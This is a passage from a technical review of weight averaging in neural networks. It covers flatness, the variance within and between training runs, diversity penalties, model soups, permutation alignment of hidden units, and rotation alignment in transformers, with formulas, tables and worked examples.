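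Width in random directions is hard to interpret, however, because many of them barely change a network's outputs. Athiwaratkun and colleagues therefore preferred to measure width along lines between checkpoints. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in curvature. In the two-weight network with output uvx and loss ½(uv − 1)², the weights (1, 1) and (4, ¼) both give the output x, but the total curvature, u² + v², is 2 at the first point and about 16 at the second, so flatness alone cannot determine how well a network handles new data.

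Under distribution shift, there is more direct evidence against flatness as a full explanation. On one DomainBed test, Ramé and colleagues found that sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which seeks flat regions, reached minima at least as flat as averaging did, but with lower accuracy. Combining the two made the minima flatter still without improving on averaging alone. Cha and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern across all five collections, using SWAD, a method that averages weights along a single run:

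| | Ordinary training | SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Average along the run | 66.9% | 65.5% |

Ramé and colleagues attribute this to a loss of diversity. Two checkpoints from a SAM run made more similar errors than two from an ordinary run, so averaging had less variance to remove. These results show that flatness alone does not explain the gain from averaging. It may still play a role, since SAM did help single models and earlier work had found combining SAM with averaging useful on ordinary test data.

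### Noise within a run and differences between runs

Averaging the weights from a single run may help mainly by removing noise. If the weights SGD visits at a high learning rate were independent random draws centred on the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, averaging n of them would divide the expected excess loss by n. Izmailov and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 300 epochs at a fixed learning rate. Networks from the later epochs had an accuracy of about 65%, and their average reached 81.7%. A standard 200-epoch run with a falling learning rate reached 80.8%.

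This agrees with the suggestion in *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025) that averaging may substitute for lowering the learning rate. Crisostomi treats such running averages as a special case of model merging, and argues that the theory connecting merging with optimisation is still largely unexplored.

Developers of language models still use both explanations. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an average of the last six pretraining checkpoints beat each of the six, and credits lower variance and a flatter region for the gain. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) reports trying 22 averages and finding none that was uniformly better than the checkpoint already selected. That standard is demanding because an average must do well on every measure. There may also have been little noise left to remove if the learning rate had already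 fallen far enough.

Averaging separate runs can remove errors that averaging within a run cannot. Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, analysed both kinds of averaging for language models that branch from a shared checkpoint. They start from an identity that holds in any quadratic bowl. If training produces random weights θ with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, then

E[L(θ)] − L* = ½(μ − θ*)ᵀH(μ − θ*) + ½ tr(HΣ)

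where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first term is a bias, the loss caused by the mean weights being away from the minimum. The second is a variance, the loss caused by individual models scattering around that mean. Unlike in the decomposition of Ramé and colleagues, both terms concern weights rather than outputs.

The theorem then splits the variance into V_intra, the fluctuation within a run, and V_inter, the differences that persist between runs. For N runs with K checkpoints from each, the expected excess loss is

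B(K) + V_intra/(N K_eff) + V_inter/N

B(K) is the remaining bias. K_eff is the effective number of independent checkpoints per run, which is usually less than K because nearby checkpoints resemble one another. Suppose B = 0.02, V_intra = 0.06, V_inter = 0.04 and K_eff = 3, with the same bias in every case:

| Models averaged | Expected excess loss |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint | 0.120 |
| Several checkpoints from one run | 0.080 |
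| One checkpoint from each of four runs | 0.045 |
| Several checkpoints from each of four runs | 0.035 |

The excess loss in this example stays above 0.06 however many checkpoints come from a single run, because V_inter remains. Huang and colleagues choose the K checkpoints with the lowest validation loss, so a larger K eventually brings in weaker checkpoints and can raise B(K). With more runs, extra checkpoints have less noise left to remove, so the best value of K falls. If the training budget is fixed, more runs must also be shorter, which may leave them all further from the minimum.

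The theorem assumes that the runs are independent, and that all the checkpoints and their averages lie in one region where the validation loss is quadratic. To keep the runs compatible, Huang and colleagues exclude any run whose training loss differs from the main run's by more than 1%. This is a weak check, because networks from separate starts can have almost equal losses and still have a high loss barrier between them. Huang and colleagues also test the lines between runs, which is more informative, but they acknowledge that low loss on those lines does not show that the whole region is well behaved.

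## Pushing the endpoints apart: diversity and its cost

Averaging removes more error when the models make different mistakes, provided that their weights can still be interpolated. Adding a term to the training loss that penalises similarity between the models can make them more diverse. This has helped when a single run trains a whole line of networks. For networks fine-tuned separately and averaged afterwards, it has reduced accuracy overall, and varying the training recipe has worked better.

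### The penalty on the angle between endpoints

In *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, Wortsman and colleagues add this penalty to the loss when they train a line:

β cos²(θ₁, θ₂) = β(θ₁ · θ₂)² / (‖θ₁‖²‖θ₂‖²)

Here β is the strength of the penalty, and cos(θ₁, θ₂) is the cosine of the angle between the endpoints, measured at the origin of weight space. The penalty is zero when the endpoints are at right angles, and rises to β when they point in the same or opposite directions.

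They aimed for a right angle because networks from separate runs, which make good ensembles, have a cosine of about zero between them. The penalty must use the squared cosine because the cosine itself is lowest at −1, so penalising it would drive the endpoints towards opposite directions. The midpoint of two opposite vectors of equal length has every weight equal to zero.

Two sets of random starting weights are already almost perpendicular, as random directions nearly always are in a space with so many dimensions. Training makes them more alike. Each update moves both endpoints in the same direction, so they share a growing component, while weight decay shrinks their initial difference. With the learning rate, momentum and weight decay of the CIFAR-10 experiments, weight decay alone would reduce that difference to about 4% of its initial size by the end of training. The penalty counteracts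 this by increasing the angle between the endpoints.

Training could satisfy a penalty on distance just by making the endpoints' weights larger, without making the networks behave any differently. If batch normalisation follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights by ten has no effect on the network's output, because the normalisation then divides by a standard deviation that is also ten times larger. A penalty on angle avoids this, because lengthening a vector doesn't change its angle to another. This penalty leaves out batch normalisation's own scales and shifts, because the scales start at 1 and mostly stay positive, so they would look similar in any two networks.

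Suppose both endpoints have length 10 and the cosine of the angle between them is c. Then the distance between them is 10√(2 − 2c), and the length of the midpoint is 10√((1 + c)/2).

| Cosine | Angle | Distance between endpoints | Length of midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 14.1 | 7.1 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 6.3 | 9.5 |

The right angle between the endpoints' weight vectors more than doubles the distance between them, but it also makes the midpoint's weight vector shorter than theirs. Batch normalisation cancels the effect of this shrinkage. Without normalisation, shrinking the weights of 20 successive layers to 71% of their size would weaken the signal about a thousandfold, so joint training would have to find endpoints that avoid this.

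### What the penalty changes

Wortsman and colleagues compared lines trained with β set to 0, 1 and 2. With β = 0, combining the outputs of networks from opposite ends did not produce a highly accurate ensemble, which suggests that they made much the same mistakes. The penalty tended to improve both the ensembles and the individual networks on the line, so it had no obvious drawback in this setting.

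The endpoints did not collapse together without the penalty, but they ended much closer. For ResNet50 on ImageNet, the final distances were:

| Endpoints | Distance |
|---|---|
| Trained line, β = 0 | about 40 |
| Trained line, β = 1 | about 127 |
| Separate runs | about 173 |

On CIFAR-10, the distance between the endpoints was 13 without the penalty. With β = 1, the endpoints stayed about as far apart throughout training as two sets of random starting weights.

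The difference between 127 and 173 probably matters less than it appears to. Both pairs of endpoints are almost perpendicular, so if the two endpoints in each pair have equal lengths, those lengths are about 90 for the trained line and 122 for the other pair. The distances then differ only because the lengths do, and batch normalisation largely cancels differences in length. If the endpoints trained without the penalty also had a length of about 90, their distance of 40 would correspond to an angle of only 26°.

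The endpoints' predictions also differed more for lines trained with β = 1 than for lines trained without the penalty. Wortsman and colleagues measured this by total variation distance, averaged over the test images. The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two networks' predicted probabilities. For example, if one network gives two labels probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other gives both 0.5, the distance is 0.2.

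For a simplex, each batch penalises one randomly chosen pair of endpoints. Six endpoints form 15 pairs, so each pair is penalised once every 15 batches on average. The average distance between endpoints therefore falls as their number grows.

### Penalising similar features

Perpendicular weights do not guarantee different behaviour, since networks with very different weights can compute the same function. In an appendix, Wortsman and colleagues therefore tried penalising similarity between the networks' features, the values that the second-to-last layer passes to the output layer. They split each batch into groups, gave each group its own α, and added a penalty proportional to

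|αⱼ − αₖ| cos²(φⱼ, φₖ)

where φⱼ and φₖ are the features of the networks at αⱼ and αₖ. The first factor allows neighbouring networks to be similar. If the cosine between the features is 0.5, two networks at 0.1 and 0.9 incur a penalty of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2, while two at 0.4 and 0.5 incur 0.025.

This penalty tended to improve both individual networks and ensembles, on lines and on curves. Without the penalty, using several values of α per batch also tended to help.

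Two networks can have perpendicular features and still behave identically. The earlier network with output (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x is an example when v₁ and v₂ are both 1. Its hidden units have the values (x, 0) when u = (1, 0) and (0, x) when u = (0, 1), but the output is x in both cases.

Wortsman and colleagues also applied the cosine penalty to the checkpoints that stochastic weight averaging (SWA) collects from a single run, but it did not improve the results. They give no explanation. Unlike line training, SWA never computes the loss of the averaged network during training, so nothing corrects the average if the penalty moves the checkpoints to weights whose average performs poorly.

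### When pushing models apart makes the average worse

Separately fine-tuned models have the same problem, and the evidence against penalties is more detailed here. *Lo-fi* (Wortsman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2022) studied fine-tuning spread over several machines. Normally the machines exchange gradients at every step, which keeps their copies of the model identical. In lo-fi, each machine fine-tunes its own copy on its own share of the data, and the copies are averaged once at the end. With four machines and DeiT-base, a vision transformer, a single copy scored 85.66% on ImageNet and the averaged model scored 86.00%, compared with 85.96% for ordinary training.

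The researchers then tried to increase the 0.34-point benefit of averaging by making the copies' predictions differ more. This required pairs of machines to process the same images, which the researchers arranged using CutMix, a form of augmentation that pastes part of one image into another. Sharing data lowered accuracy by about 0.15 points, probably because it made the copies more alike. They then added a loss term based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of predicted probabilities is from another. Depending on its sign, the term pushed the two copies' predictions apart or pulled them together.

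Pushing the predictions apart increased the benefit of averaging but lowered the accuracy of the individual copies by at least as much. The accuracy of the average is the mean accuracy of the copies plus the benefit of averaging. If the benefit rose from 0.34 to 0.50 points while the copies lost 0.25 points each, the average would lose 0.09 points. Pulling the predictions together improved the copies but reduced the benefit of averaging, and again lowered the accuracy of the average.

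Wortsman and colleagues tried other ways to push the models apart. They used different measures of distance, acted only on examples that the models got wrong, pushed apart the weights instead of the predictions, and confined the push to directions in which the predictions normally vary little. None of these variants gained enough from averaging to make up for the weaker individual models. Wortsman and colleagues suggest that random seeds alone may already produce the best amount of diversity, though they note that their search was not exhaustive.

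Some loss of individual accuracy can still be worthwhile. Each copy trained on smaller batches but kept the learning rate intended for the full batch. This made its updates noisier, and its accuracy fell early in fine-tuning before recovering, but changing the learning rate made the final average worse. Dividing the same 32 processors into more than 4 separate groups lowered the average's accuracy. It scored 85.95% with 2 groups, 86.00% with 4, 85.85% with 8 and 85.73% with 16.

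Two differences could explain why a penalty helped trained lines but not these models. First, line training directly lowers the loss in the middle of the line, so the middle can be accurate even if the penalty makes the endpoints worse. Lo-fi trains only the endpoints, so a penalty that makes them worse also makes their average worse. Second, without a penalty, the ends of a trained line are too similar to make a good ensemble, whereas the lo-fi copies already differ because they train on different data. No experiment has separated these explanations.

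Penalties have had mixed results even for ensembles, whose members need not be linearly connected. In the doctoral thesis *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Yunis trained networks to have different internal representations, according to a measure that ignores the order of the hidden units. On images, a simple classifier was substantially more accurate with these networks' combined features than with features from networks that differed only randomly. For language models, no version of the method did better than random differences, and terms that rewarded different predictions had no significant effect either.

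### Diversity from varied training recipes

Diverse Weight Averaging, a method from Ramé and colleagues, creates diversity without a penalty. It fine-tunes copies of one pretrained network with different learning rates, weight decay, dropout, augmentations and numbers of steps, then averages their weights. Ramé and colleagues tested whether this diversity helps on OfficeHome, a set of images of everyday objects in four styles, by training on three styles and testing on the fourth, art. They measured the diversity of each pair of models by dividing the number of different errors by the number of simultaneous errors. The more diverse the models were, the more the accuracy of the weight-averaged model exceeded the mean accuracy of the individual models, and this effect was stronger when more models were averaged.

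Models from different runs were more diverse than checkpoints from one run. Ramé and colleagues compared averages of up to 60 models of each kind. Both averages started at about the same accuracy and improved as models were added, but the average of models from different runs gradually became more accurate than the average of checkpoints from one run.

Varying the training objective increased diversity further. Some runs used ordinary training, some used Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and some used Coral, which encourages features to have similar statistics across styles. Averages of 60 models trained with a single objective scored 67.7%, 68.4% and 68.2% on the art images, while an average of 60 models drawn from all three scored 69.1%.

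The average could be less accurate than its members when the ranges of settings were extreme or when the output layers started from different random weights. The models were diverse, but their weights were too far apart to average well. Even with moderate ranges, some runs can turn out badly. On a set of wildlife photographs, the uniform average of 20 models scored 48.9%, while an average that left out harmful runs scored 50.5%.

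Jain, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *DART*, deal with this problem by averaging repeatedly during training, before the copies can drift too far apart. For CIFAR-100, their procedure has four steps:

1. Train one network for 300 epochs on images altered in three ways: by AutoAugment, which applies a range of distortions, by Cutout, which blanks out a patch, or by CutMix.
2. Make three copies and train each with only one of these augmentations, on a third of the data.
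3. After 50 epochs, average the copies' weights and restart all three from the average.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until epoch 600.

The table shows test accuracy for WideResNet-28-10. The second and third rows are single networks whose weights are a running average over training.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning Neural Network Subspaces* | 97.46% | 83.91% |
| One network, best single augmentation | 97.50% | 84.20% |
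| One network, mixed augmentations | 97.69% | 85.57% |
| DART | 97.96% | 86.46% |

Jain and colleagues attribute subspace training's lower accuracy than DART to its not directly lowering the loss of the individual endpoints. The table gives only limited support for this. On CIFAR-100, a single network trained with mixed augmentations closes about two-thirds of the gap between subspace training and DART, without combining any branches.

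Much of DART's gain also came without deliberate diversity. When all three copies used the same mixture of augmentations and differed only by random training noise, accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 86.13%. Giving each copy its own augmentation added 0.33 points. On ImageNet, the gains over a single network were smaller: 0.41 points when all copies used the same augmentation and 0.14 when each used a different one.

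Accuracy was stable when the copies were averaged every 10 to 80 epochs but dropped when they trained alone for longer. In a more extreme test, Jain and colleagues gave the copies 50 epochs of shared training, kept the learning rate at 0.1 and averaged only once. The later they averaged, the less accurate the result was, and at epoch 500 its accuracy was about zero.

A shared start therefore doesn't guarantee that networks will stay connected through long training. In Frankle and colleagues' experiments, networks of other designs stayed connected to the end of training after a much shorter shared period. The constant high learning rate probably explains part of the difference, since it keeps the copies' weights changing instead of letting them settle.

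### Should the models in a soup be similar?

Two studies of fine-tuned CLIP models seem to conflict on this. Both measure the angle between the models' updates, θ₁ − θ₀ and θ₂ − θ₀, where θ₀ is the pretrained model. The β penalty instead uses the angle between the models themselves, measured from the origin. Suppose the pretrained weights have length 100, and two fine-tuning runs each move them a distance of 5, at right angles to θ₀ and to each other. The updates are then 90° apart, but the models are only 4° apart as measured from the origin.

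In *Model soups*, Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models with different seeds, learning rates and augmentations. For each pair, they compared the accuracy of the midpoint with the mean accuracy of the two models, averaging over ImageNet and five shifted test sets. The midpoint's advantage tended to grow with the angle between the two models' fine-tuning updates.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues concluded that models merge better when their updates are similar. They took 70 models from the original soup experiments and merged all 2,415 pairs with Model Stock, the method that moves an average back towards the pretrained weights. Many merged models did worse than the better model of their pair, both on ImageNet and under distribution shift. The pairs that improved on both had well-aligned updates, which they illustrated with the layer-by-layer similarities of one randomly chosen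 pair that improved and one that got worse.

They also used similarity to build soups. Starting with the model that was most accurate on ImageNet, they added any model whose update had a high enough average cosine similarity with the updates already in the soup. These soups performed about as well as greedy soups but didn't require testing each addition on validation images.

The merging method could explain much of the disagreement about pairs. In each layer, Model Stock multiplies the average update by 2c/(1 + c), where c is the cosine between the two updates. This factor is 0.89 for c = 0.8, 0.33 for c = 0.2, and zero for c = 0, where the merged layer is the same as the pretrained one. A pair with perpendicular updates therefore cannot do well under this rule, even if its plain midpoint would be excellent.

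The choice of baseline matters too, since a midpoint can beat the mean accuracy of the two models and still be less accurate than the better one. Models trained with very different settings are likely to have both a wide angle between them and unequal accuracies, so their midpoint can look good compared with the mean and bad compared with the better model.

Comparing a merged model with the better of its two endpoints also makes weak pairs look successful. When Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues merged the best model on ImageNet with the best under shift, the result scored 79.4% on ImageNet and 50.5% under shift, slightly below the pair's highest scores of 80.4% and 50.7%. Merging the worst model on ImageNet with the worst under shift gave 78.1% and 47.8%, above that pair's highest scores of 76.5% and 38.6%. The weak pair counts as the success, although its merged model is less accurate than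 the strong pair's on both measures.

The range of learning rates explains less. The angle experiment in *Model soups* used only learning rates below 10⁻⁴, because the midpoint loses accuracy when the rate is too high. But the search that produced the 70 models hardly exceeded that limit, since it drew its rates from between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴. It did vary more settings than the angle experiment, including weight decay, label smoothing and the number of epochs, which could have made some pairs incompatible.

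The most likely reason the similarity filter works is that it excludes badly trained models. The soup starts with the most accurate model, so models with similar updates are probably well trained too. One could test this by comparing the filter's soups with soups of equally accurate but less similar models.

The two findings are compatible if wider angles help only while the models remain connected and similarly accurate. The results of Ramé and colleagues fit this pattern, since diversity helped with moderate ranges of settings and averaging failed with extreme ones. A direct test would compare the accuracy of each of the 2,415 pairs' plain midpoint with the pair's mean accuracy and with that of its better model. The 70 models are public, so this test would need no new training.

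### How different are linearly connected endpoints?

Linearly connected endpoints can differ in many directions in weight space. Yunis examined groups of endpoints that had split from a shared run late enough for their average to outperform them. A group of P points can span at most P − 1 dimensions. Three points span two dimensions if they form a triangle, but only one if they lie on a line. Yunis measured the spread in successive perpendicular directions using singular values, which are zero in any direction where the points don't differ.

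In every network tested, the singular values stayed above zero for all P − 1 directions. For a ResNet, the spread was roughly equal in all of them. For LeNet, the values showed no sign of falling to zero even with 300 endpoints. They also didn't drop suddenly at the number of network outputs, as they might if the endpoints could differ in only one way per output.

This shows that the endpoints do not lie along a few shared directions, but it is weak evidence of functional diversity. If training only added independent random noise to each copy's weights, 300 copies would also spread in 299 directions, even if they all gave the same answers. Predictions are a better measure of functional diversity. In Lion and colleagues' experiments without distillation, an ensemble of linearly connected networks improved on its average member by 2.4 points, half the gain of an ensemble of networks trained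 from separate starts.

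## Networks from different random starts: reordering the hidden units

Two networks trained from different random starts can compute the same function, yet averaging their weights can still produce an inaccurate network because their hidden units may be in a different order. Reordering one network's units to match the other's before averaging removes the barrier between some very wide networks and lowers it between many others.

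### Two units in swapped order

A network with one input x and two hidden units is enough to show the problem. Each unit multiplies x by an input weight and applies ReLU, a function that keeps positive values and turns negative ones into zero. The network then multiplies each unit's value by an output weight and adds the results. With input weights (1, −1) and output weights (1, −1), it computes

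ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x

The first unit handles positive inputs and the second handles negative ones. Swapping the units gives input weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 1), and the network still computes x. But at the midpoint between the two versions, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs 0 for every input.

At a general α, the input weights and the output weights are both (1 − 2α, −(1 − 2α)), and the output is (1 − 2α)²x. If the correct output is x, the squared error on inputs of 1 and −1 is

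[1 − (1 − 2α)²]²

This is zero at both ends, 0.13 at α = 0.1, 0.56 at α = 0.25 and 1 at the midpoint. Swapping one endpoint's units back before averaging removes the barrier, because the endpoints are then identical.

A layer of n hidden units has n! possible orders, or about 10¹¹⁶⁶ for 512 units. The random initial weights influence which function each unit learns, so two separate runs have almost no chance of ending with the same order.

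Trained networks can fail in a similar way. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) trained several copies of graph neural networks, which make predictions about linked data such as molecules or web pages. The copies started from different random weights but ended with very similar predictions, so differences in what they had learned are unlikely to explain why a soup of their weights generally did worse than a single copy. On regression tasks, the soup's predictions were about as inaccurate as giving the same answer every time. On classification tasks, even the best soup was less accurate than the worst single copy. Vieira and colleagues attribute the failure to the order of the units, but they did not test this explanation, since they averaged the weights without reordering the units.

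### The permutation conjecture

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, for almost any two sufficiently wide networks trained by SGD from separate starts, some reordering of one network's hidden units removes the barrier between them. The two networks would then lie in the same basin, though they need not compute exactly the same function.

Their evidence was mostly indirect. They compared the barriers between separately trained networks with those between randomly reordered copies of one trained network. The two sets of barriers changed in similar ways with width and depth, as expected if the conjecture is true. They also proved a version of the conjecture for networks with one hidden layer, but only at random initialisation, before training.

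Finding one reordering without a barrier confirms the conjecture for a given pair of networks, but a failed search doesn't refute it, because the search may have missed such a reordering.

Reordering hidden units cannot connect every pair of equivalent networks. The two-weight network with output uvx has only one hidden unit, so there is nothing to reorder, and the barrier between (4, ¼) and (¼, 4) remains. Dividing u by 16 and multiplying v by 16 removes the barrier, because it turns the first endpoint into the second without changing the output.

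### Weight matching in Git Re-Basin

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) introduced three ways to search for a good reordering. Activation matching compares the units' values on the same data. Weight matching compares only the weights, so it needs no data. The third method uses gradients to lower the loss of the interpolated network directly.

Let Aₖ and Bₖ be the two networks' weight matrices leading into layer k, with one row for each unit in that layer. A permutation matrix Pₖ puts the second network's units in layer k into a new order. This changes Bₖ to PₖBₖPₖ₋₁ᵀ, where Pₖ₋₁ᵀ keeps the incoming weights attached to the right units after the previous layer has been reordered too. Weight matching looks for the orders that bring the two networks closest together, by minimising

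Σₖ ‖Aₖ − PₖBₖPₖ₋₁ᵀ‖²

Finding the best orders for all layers at once is too hard for large networks, so the algorithm improves one layer at a time:

1. Start with the second network's units in their original order.
2. Choose a hidden layer and keep the order of every other layer fixed.
3. Score each possible pair of units, one from each network. Multiply their corresponding incoming weights and add up the products, do the same for their outgoing weights, and add the two sums.
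4. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score, and reorder the second network's layer to match.
5. Go through the other layers in the same way, and repeat until no order changes.

The highest total score also gives the smallest distance, because reordering changes the position of the weights but not their size. For the two-unit network and its swapped copy, the scores are:

| | Copy's unit 1 | Copy's unit 2 |
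|---|---|---|
| Original's unit 1 | −2 | 2 |
| Original's unit 2 | 2 | −2 |

Keeping the order scores −4 and swapping scores 4, so the algorithm swaps the units and recovers the original network.

Step 4 has to consider all the pairs together. Suppose one unit scores 0.9 and 0.8 with its two possible partners, and another unit scores 0.7 and 0.1 with the same two. Taking the highest score first gives 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, while the other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. This is the linear assignment problem, which fast algorithms solve exactly. The process as a whole can still miss the best overall order, because it stops once no change to a single layer improves the result.

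With weight matching, Ainsworth and colleagues achieved the first zero-barrier connection between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10. Their ResNet-20s used layer normalisation and were 32 times as wide as the standard version, which multiplies the number of weights by about 1,000, from 274,000 to roughly 280 million. Width appears to be essential, because large barriers remained when Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, applied the same algorithm to ResNet-20s of normal and double width. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a counterexample to the conjecture that all solutions share one basin after reordering, so the conjecture can hold only for typical networks, not for every pair.

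### Restoring the signal after alignment

Some of the barrier that remains after alignment comes from the loss of variance that Jordan and colleagues found inside averaged networks. Recomputing the batch normalisation statistics corrects this in networks that have them. Jordan and colleagues designed REPAIR to make a similar correction in networks without batch normalisation.

REPAIR first measures each hidden unit's mean and standard deviation in the two endpoints, m₁, s₁, m₂ and s₂. The same unit in the interpolated network should then have

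mean m = (1 − α)m₁ + αm₂

standard deviation s = (1 − α)s₁ + αs₂

If its value z actually has mean m₀ and standard deviation s₀, REPAIR replaces z with

m + s(z − m₀)/s₀

If a unit's variance has fallen to 70% of its intended level, its standard deviation is at 84%, so the correction multiplies the unit's variation by about 1.2. This restores the strength of each unit's signal, but it cannot recover the details that cancelled out when two imperfectly matched units were averaged. The ResNet-50s on ImageNet, for example, still had a large barrier after both alignment and recomputation.

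The scaling and shift can become part of the unit's weights and bias, so the corrected network takes no more computation to run. In a network without batch normalisation, however, the new weights no longer lie exactly on the linear path. Success with REPAIR therefore shows that a simple correction can restore the averaged network's accuracy, which is a weaker result than linear mode connectivity.

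### Why width helps

The best theoretical support for the conjecture comes from treating the units of a wide layer as a random sample. The wider the networks, the more likely every unit in one has a close counterpart in the other. For example, suppose each unit had one weight, drawn at random between 0 and 1. Sorting the units of two networks by weight and pairing them in order would leave an average gap between paired weights of about 0.14 with 10 units per network, but only 0.014 with 1,000.

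Ferbach and colleagues (2024), in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport*, turned this idea into a theorem about trained networks with one hidden layer. The output is the average contribution of N hidden units,

f(x, θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ aᵢσ(wᵢ · x)

where wᵢ and aᵢ are the input and output weights of unit i, and σ is the nonlinear function. The main assumptions are:

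- The function σ is bounded and has a bounded slope. Sigmoid functions qualify but ReLU does not, although Ferbach and colleagues note that a weaker condition would be enough.
- The inputs are bounded, and the initial weights of all units in both networks are independent draws from the same bounded distribution.
- SGD trains both networks for the same time, with steps that are small enough for the width.
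- Certain averages over the data change smoothly with the weights.

Under these assumptions, choose any error tolerance e and any probability of failure δ. If N is large enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ there is a reordering θ₂′ of the second network such that, for almost every input and every α,

|f(x, (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂′) − [(1 − α)f(x, θ₁) + αf(x, θ₂)]| ≤ e

The interpolated network gives almost the same output as a weighted ensemble of the endpoints. The squared error of such an ensemble is never higher than the weighted mean of its members' errors, so the barrier in squared error becomes arbitrarily small as N grows.

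The proof relies on no single unit in a very wide network of this kind having much influence on the others. Each unit responds to the combined output of all the units, which is nearly the same in both runs. After training, the two sets of units therefore still resemble independent samples from one distribution, so a good one-to-one pairing between them exists.

This can require very wide networks. When each unit has d weights that vary freely, with d above 2, the typical distance between paired units shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the number of units in the layer. With d = 10, halving the distance takes 1,024 times as many units. Real networks may need far less width if training confines their weights to fewer effective dimensions. In experiments with fully connected networks on MNIST, Ferbach and colleagues found that connectivity was correlated with this effective dimension.

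For deeper networks, the results also require the weights of different units in a layer to be independent. This is true at random initialisation, but nobody has shown it for deep networks after training. The theorem is therefore good evidence that width helps, but it doesn't prove the conjecture for the deep ReLU networks that people normally train.

### Three or more networks

Aligning every pair of networks does not guarantee a common order for all of them. Suppose three networks each have two hidden units with two weights per unit, and that the second unit's weights are always the negative of the first's. The first units are:

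| Network | Weights of first unit |
|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) |
| B | (0.5, 0.87) |
| C | (−0.5, 0.87) |

The dot product of the first units' weights is 0.5 for A and B and for B and C, so weight matching leaves the order of the units unchanged for both pairs. For A and C it is −0.5, so weight matching swaps the units. Aligning C to A directly therefore gives the opposite order from aligning it through B.

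For larger groups of networks, Git Re-Basin repeatedly takes one network and aligns it to the mean of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that before the networks are aligned, their mean may be a very poor network that lies in no basin, which makes it an unreliable target. The paper proposes aligning and merging the networks in pairs instead, then doing the same with the results, so that eight networks become four, then two, then one. This takes more computation, and errors from a bad early merge would carry into the later ones.

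Crisostomi's method reorders the hidden units of all the networks in a group at the same time, matching them to one shared arrangement, so no network has to be chosen as the reference. Mapping units from network A to B to C and back to A then always returns each unit to its original place. This guarantees consistent orders, but the average can still be inaccurate because matched units can differ.

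The choice of alignment method may also affect how well results for pairs of networks extend to groups. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis by Ito and colleagues, according to which, if weight matching connects network A to both B and C, B and C are more likely to be connected to each other than if the alignment came from minimising the loss between pairs. A method that minimises the loss can find an order of the hidden units that keeps the loss low along one line without matching the units well in general.

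### Rotations in transformers

Reordering the units is less effective for transformers, partly because their weights can change in more ways without affecting the output. A transformer represents each word fragment or image patch as a vector, and every layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Before each reading, a normalisation step rescales the vector according to its length. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so the vectors can all be rotated without changing the output if the weights that read from or write to them are rotated to match. There are infinitely many rotations but only finitely many ways to order the units, so two transformers can be misaligned in ways that no reordering would correct.

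Theus and colleagues combine rotations with reorderings. They first use weight matching to find one rotation for the vectors, an order for the attention heads in each layer, and an order for the hidden units in each feed-forward layer. Attention heads are the parallel components that move information between positions in the text or image. They then refine this solution with learned matching, which uses gradient descent. Each step draws α between 0.4 and 0.6, computes the loss of the interpolated network, and adjusts the rotation and the orders to lower it.

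They tested the method on small vision transformers (ViTs) and on two small GPT-2 models trained from scratch on books. In both cases, the models started from different random seeds. The table gives the barriers in test loss.

| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
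| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Learned matching needs the rotation, since the barriers remained when it could only reorder. The gradient steps barely changed the orders that weight matching had found and mostly made small corrections to the rotation. But the starting point still mattered on CIFAR-10, where learned matching removed the barrier within two epochs when it started from weight matching, but not within 15 epochs when it started from no alignment.

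The remaining GPT-2 barrier is a loss increase of 0.41, which raises perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per word fragment) by about 50%. This increase in loss is within the range that Zhang and colleagues found for small GPT-2 models.

Learned matching, like joint training of a line, lowers the loss of networks between the endpoints. But it can only rewrite each endpoint in an equivalent form, whereas joint training can change what the endpoints compute. The success of learned matching is therefore evidence about separately trained networks, though finding the path requires data and additional training.

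### Attention heads and mixtures of experts

Attention heads also allow changes other than reordering that leave their output the same. A head compares two positions by multiplying one position's vector by a query matrix Q and the other's by a key matrix K, and only the product QKᵀ affects the result. For any invertible matrix M, replacing Q with QM and K with K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves this product unchanged. Two heads can therefore behave identically even though their matrices look unrelated, and averaging those matrices can give a head that behaves differently from both.

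*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that how much of this freedom exists depends on how the model represents word order. The original transformer adds a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors, which leaves the freedom intact. Many recent language models instead use rotary encoding, which places a rotation R between the two matrices, giving QRKᵀ. The angle of R depends on the distance between the two positions, so M now cancels only if swapping its order with R leaves the product unchanged at every distance.

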